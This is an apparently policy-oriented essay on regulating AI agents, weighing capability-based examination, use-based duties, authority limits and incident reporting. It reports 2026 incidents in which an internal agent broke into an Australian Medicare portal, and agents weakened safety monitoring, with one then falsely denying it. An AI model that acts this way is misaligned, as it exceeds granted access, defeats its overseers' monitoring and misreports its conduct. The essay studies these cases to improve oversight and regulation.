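In June, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to study public spending on medicine. On the 19th, it gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised how long OpenAI had taken to report it.

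The delay had several causes. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the breach, it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

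In October OpenAI disclosed two further cases, both inside the company. The agents considered whether to preserve OpenAI's safety monitoring, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour may be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

These agents had permission to do research and maintain software. An auditor who read only their instructions would have recorded modest, sensible permissions and been wrong about what the agents went on to do. Permitted autonomy is a reliable measure only when something other than the model enforces the limits. Even then, it has a further weakness. In the October cases, the agents interfered with part of the system meant to detect when an agent exceeds those limits.

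Until then, the recorded incidents had been somewhat reassuring. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent knowingly went beyond its task and acted deceptively. None of the agents had effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That judgment holds only if someone runs the monitoring and keeps agents away from its controls.

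Such events can matter even if they are extremely rare. If one run in 100 million went beyond its permissions, a company with two billion runs would have 20 cases to find. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted by Coker, concludes that if a well-resourced laboratory cannot see such events in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either unless they monitor their agents while the agents are running.

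The incidents strengthen the comparison with aircraft, because the harm did not come from a user's request. They also weaken the case for relying on a test before release. The agent in the Medicare case was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so a test the week before release could have come too late. A test of separate skills might also have missed the danger. Commenting on another incident in July, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that evaluators must look at the full course of an agent's actions, because the danger had developed through a sequence of them (quoted by Scimex, 2026).

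These cases seem to require a measure of a model's tendency to overstep, separate from its capability and its permitted use. Two models may be equally able to break into a portal, but one does so once in a thousand blocked requests and the other never does. OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether its models are prone to evade monitoring. A regulator would want those results at least as much as a measurement of the models' time horizon.

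Regulators also need to hear about the failures. According to Fortune (2026), no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind, although the EU AI Act might. LawAI wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and a clearer view of the agents that companies run internally. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) discusses what a report should include and what information developers and deployers should keep for investigators. Keeping this information takes money and storage, and it may contain customers' data, but without it a rule on use depends on what companies choose to disclose.

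### Examining by capability, regulating by use

Several proposals combine the two measures because each covers some of the other's failures. They select models for examination based on capability, or a proxy for it, and assign duties based on use. In a version of this argument published in Tech Policy Press, training compute may trigger closer scrutiny but should not be the main basis for regulation, because context is a better indicator of harm.

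The scheme might work as follows for a firm that handles invoices.

| Agent | Examination of the model | Duties for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model that sorts invoices offline | None | Hardly any |
| Weak model that pays suppliers | None | Spending limit, logs, a named person in charge |
| Strong model that sorts invoices offline | Developer's tests, checked by outsiders | Proof that the system is really offline |
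| Strong model that pays suppliers and browses the web | The same | Spending limit, logs, live monitoring, incident reports |

Examiners would have to share their results with the firms that use the model. If they found that a model sometimes ignores an instruction to ask before paying, every firm that gave it a payment tool would need a limit that the payment service enforces. Examiners would in turn use incident reports to decide what to test next. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, suggest matching the tests to how much autonomy an agent is allowed. Testers could concentrate on how well agents plan when they are allowed to act almost alone, and on whether they know when to ask when they must consult their users.

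Most laws that select models for examination use proxies rather than measuring autonomy. California's law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation. New York adopted the same language in March 2026. These figures are easy to check, but the Center points out that a badly drawn threshold burdens harmless models or misses risky ones. For example, a small developer with an exceptionally good hacking model could fall below both thresholds.

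The combined scheme is also expensive, though most of the cost may come from the duties on use. Suppose that each examination costs €5 million and ten models a year need one, while the duties on use cost 200,000 firms €2,000 each. The examinations would cost €50 million in total and the duties €400 million. If the examinations gave regulators enough confidence to exempt one firm in eight, they would pay for themselves. But they could also make firms careless, if managers took "examined" to mean "safe to leave alone".

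Another drawback is that neither set of rules clearly covers some events. The EU AI Act already separates models from systems, and requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems. A company whose internal agent breaks into a foreign portal could dispute whether it had a reportable incident.

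Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid drawing some of these boundaries by regulating large developers, whatever their models can do and however customers use them. Duties on the company could cover the agents it runs internally, which a rule on released models may miss and a rule on customers would certainly miss. This approach would have suited the incidents of 2026 well. It would do less about a strong open-weight model used by people with no connection to its developer, or about a firm that gives an ordinary agent far too much access.

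### Rules without autonomy

If autonomy is this hard to measure, lawmakers may do better to leave it out of their laws. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from LawAI, advises policymakers to decide which harm they want to address before they decide how to regulate. If a law against unlawful access to computers applies to the Medicare incident, it applies without anyone having to determine how autonomous the agent was. The British competition authority similarly holds businesses responsible for their AI agents as they would be for staff.

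Harm is easiest to establish after it has happened, but that is too late if the harm is irreversible or costs more than the responsible company can pay. Regulators can act earlier if they base rules on authority, meaning what an agent can do in someone's name, such as spending money, deleting records or sending messages. An inspector can list these powers from the agent's settings, and regulators can hold the firm that granted them responsible. Authority is also more directly linked to harm than autonomy is. For example, an agent that cannot make payments cannot send money to a fraudster, however autonomous it is.

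A rule on authority covers only the powers that someone granted. Nobody authorised OpenAI's agent to retrieve files from the Medicare portal, so a list of its granted powers would have omitted that power. To account for what an agent might do without authorisation, a regulator also has to assess the model's capabilities.

Autonomy returns as well, though in a smaller role. Suppose a customer service agent can issue 30 refunds an hour, each of up to €40. The most it can lose before anyone notices a fault is

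exposure = refunds per hour × maximum refund × hours between checks

The exposure is €1,200 if a person checks the agent's work every hour, but €48,000 if a person checks it once in a 40-hour week, even though the agent and its authority are the same. A law could cap the exposure at, say, €5,000 and let the firm decide whether to lower the maximum refund, slow the agent down or check more often. The firm would have to measure only one aspect of the agent's autonomy, the time it runs between checks, and would not have to assign the agent a level from 1 to 5. The checks would still have to be genuine, which an inspector could test by planting a few bad refunds.
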